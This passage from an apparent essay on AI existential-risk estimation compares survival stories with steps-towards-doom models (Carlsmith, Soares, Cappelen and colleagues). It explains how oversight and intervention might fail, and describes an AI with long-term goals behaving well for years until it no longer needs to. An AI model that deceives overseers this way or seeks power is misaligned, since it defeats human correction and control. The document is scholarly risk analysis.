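| *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research | 1 | Every country would have to give up the benefits |
| *Alignment:* powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying us | 2 | Resources are scarce, and people plan to control AIs, so goals are likely to conflict |
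| *Oversight:* people reliably find and disable the dangerous AIs | 2 | The more powerful AIs become, the more reliable the safety measures have to be |

They compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. The chance of doom is therefore the chance that all four stories fail. To take invented figures, suppose a reader gives a technical plateau a 20% chance. If there isn't one, she gives a ban 10%; if that fails too, she gives alignment 50%; and if that also fails, she gives oversight 40%. Her chance of doom is

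0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%.

The paper claims that dismissing the risk requires unreasonable confidence in these stories. Suppose an optimist gives each kind of plateau a 10% chance and wants the risk to be below 1%. He then has to be about 89% confident in alignment, and equally confident that oversight would work if alignment failed. That seems like a lot, particularly for oversight. But someone who was fairly sure of a technical plateau could put the risk below 1% with much less confidence in the other stories.

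The result isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Dung's, because the question is different. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Survival is much harder over that period, since a safety system with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. But they don't count it as doom if AIs have political control over humanity but leave people free to run their own lives, whereas Dung would call that disempowerment.

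### The same reader, different numbers

Listing ways to survive has a similar logic to listing steps towards doom, because in both kinds of list doom requires several things to happen together. Denying a step towards doom turns it into a survival story, and Cappelen and colleagues mention that this works for each of Dung's premises.

The wording can still change the answer, because many people think they should be sceptical of any specific claim about the future. A sceptic who gives each of four steps towards doom a 20% probability gets a risk of 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2%. If she instead gives each of four survival stories a 20% probability, the risk is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

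Soares objects instead that Carlsmith's argument requires many conditions to hold for doom but only one thing to go right for survival. To illustrate the reverse, he supposes that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. If someone assigned these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses the same distinction. In a conjunctive model, every condition must hold for a catastrophe to occur, while in a disjunctive model, any of several conditions can cause one.

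The table compares the chance of doom under the three approaches for a reader who gives every item on the list the same probability, conditional on what she has already supposed.

| What the reader estimates | At 20% each | At 50% each | At 80% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, all needed for doom | 0.2% | 6% | 41% |
| Four ways to survive, any one enough | 41% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Three conditions, all needed to survive | 99% | 88% | 49% |

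The first two approaches agree at 50%. The third gives a far higher risk because it assumes that missing a single condition is fatal. Carlsmith answered that the higher risk comes mostly from this assumption, and that humanity might survive without one of the three conditions. If humanity survived 30% of the time when at least one condition was missing, and always when all three were met, the survival chance in Soares's example would be about 46% instead of 22.5%.

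A reader can test her estimate by trying both kinds of list. If she gets a 5% risk from the steps and only a 50% chance of survival from the stories, she has made a mistake in one list or the other, or both, because the two figures should add up to 100%.

Dung was one of the critics whom Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered. He pointed out that they might have missed a way to survive, so their method gives only an upper bound on the risk, whereas a list of steps towards doom can give a lower bound. He had in mind a world with many superhuman AIs, in which the aligned ones hold back the others. Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this as a fifth survival story, and they offered a simple reason to prefer such a world. If each AI has a 20% chance of being aligned (an invented figure), a single dominant AI would give us a 20% chance that an aligned AI controls everything. A large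 population of AIs that bargained with one another might instead leave about 20% of resources to the aligned ones, which is safer. But the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be stronger, and it might be easy to destroy humanity even if some AIs were defending it.

They accepted that the list yields an upper bound, but thought it was probably close to the true figure. They compared this to working out whether a friend will come to a party. You list the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or the lack of a babysitter, and although there could be some other reason, there usually isn't. But we know why people miss parties because we have been to a lot of them. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI, so we have less reason to think that their list is nearly complete.

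Another critic, Rory Svarc, defended the alignment story. He argued that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other, and that AIs might want some power but not enough to wipe us out. Cappelen and colleagues replied that fear of retaliation helps restrain countries but might not restrain a vastly stronger AI. They added that they claim only that alignment could well fail, not that it almost certainly will. Their claim is supported even if the pressure to seek power lowers the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

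### Couldn't people step in?

A long list of steps towards doom also looks like a list of opportunities to prevent it. People could refuse to build the AI, discover its goals in testing, shut it down after the first accident, or unite against it later. If five such opportunities each had a 50% chance of working, only one dangerous AI in 32 would get past them all.

This is a fair objection to anyone who describes a takeover without saying why nobody stops it, but lowering Carlsmith's estimate because of it would be double counting. He gives a 35% chance that premise 4 is false, partly because he expects smaller accidents to lead people to act before AIs do a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 5 allows for further attempts to stop them.

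The chances of stopping an AI may also share a cause, like the steps in Soares's objection. Suppose half of all possible governments are competent and would have an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous AI at each opportunity, while the other half would have a 20% chance. The average chance at each opportunity is still 50%, but the AI would get past all five about 16% of the time instead of 3%, because a government that misses one opportunity is more likely to miss the others.

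Carlsmith thinks an accident could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws, and a bad enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible before. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power than they otherwise might have. People have also held back from cloning humans. But he thinks these corrections might fail for several reasons. AI could improve too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes. Safe methods could be expensive, so that careful developers fell behind careless ones. And an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until it no longer needed to.

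Soares expects people to fail to act on warnings about AI. He describes the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and doubts that it will even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. AI has far more money behind it than that research does. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but points to the reaction after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect a severe backlash, perhaps including threats to bomb countries that built large computing centres. Soares agrees that such a disaster might be enough to make people act, but thinks it unlikely that an AI could do so much harm and still be defeated.

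The historical examples don't show which of them is right, because in each example people could at least see that something had gone badly wrong. They might not see this if an AI was waiting for a better opportunity.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two of the critics Cappelen and colleagues answer, suggest that a warning might come instead from widespread job losses, which could persuade governments to ban further research. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it. The Luddites failed to stop the textile machines, and protests over automation have usually only delayed it, despite exceptions such as New Jersey, which still doesn't let drivers pump their own petrol. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change policy in China. They add that AI becomes harder to give up as the economy grows more dependent on it.

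Kate Vredenburgh, another critic, suggests there may be no obvious moment to act. If each year of progress adds only a little danger, a rule against taking serious risks might never seem to apply. Cappelen and colleagues answer that an ideal decision-maker would consider how this year's choices make it harder to stop later, and would stop once the total risk passed the limit. They agree that real politics may not work that way.

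### Which premises divide people?

Multiplying probabilities is most useful if it shows two people where they disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for points of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions and premises, and to fill in premises the guest had left unstated. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise.

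The study found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired these up across different speakers and had the models identify where the reasoning came into conflict. They then separated the *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if another one were resolved. They also compared each type of disagreement with how often premises of that type appeared in the arguments:

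| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Facts: what is true now | 39% | 19% |
| Values: what is desirable | 17% | 11% |

Causes and forecasts made up only about two fifths of the premises but about two thirds of the root disagreements. The optimists and pessimists spent much of their time on present facts but disagreed about them relatively little, and even less about values.

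One of the pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures as they go. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to remain free of faults forever. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable. According to Koçak and colleagues, they disagree at root about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from past countermeasures about a risk that allows no second chance.

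These results are limited because podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. Most of the pairs also never debated each other, and a conversation might have resolved some of their conflicts. The language models had to infer what people left unsaid. Still, Koçak and colleagues report that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also found that the dispute was mainly about causes and forecasts.

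LeCun and Yampolskiy would give very different probabilities to Carlsmith's premise 5, that serious damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. LeCun expects people and other AIs to contain the damage, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. If they agreed on every other figure in Carlsmith's table, but one gave premise 5 a probability of 2% and the other 95%, their overall results would be about 0.3% and 12%.
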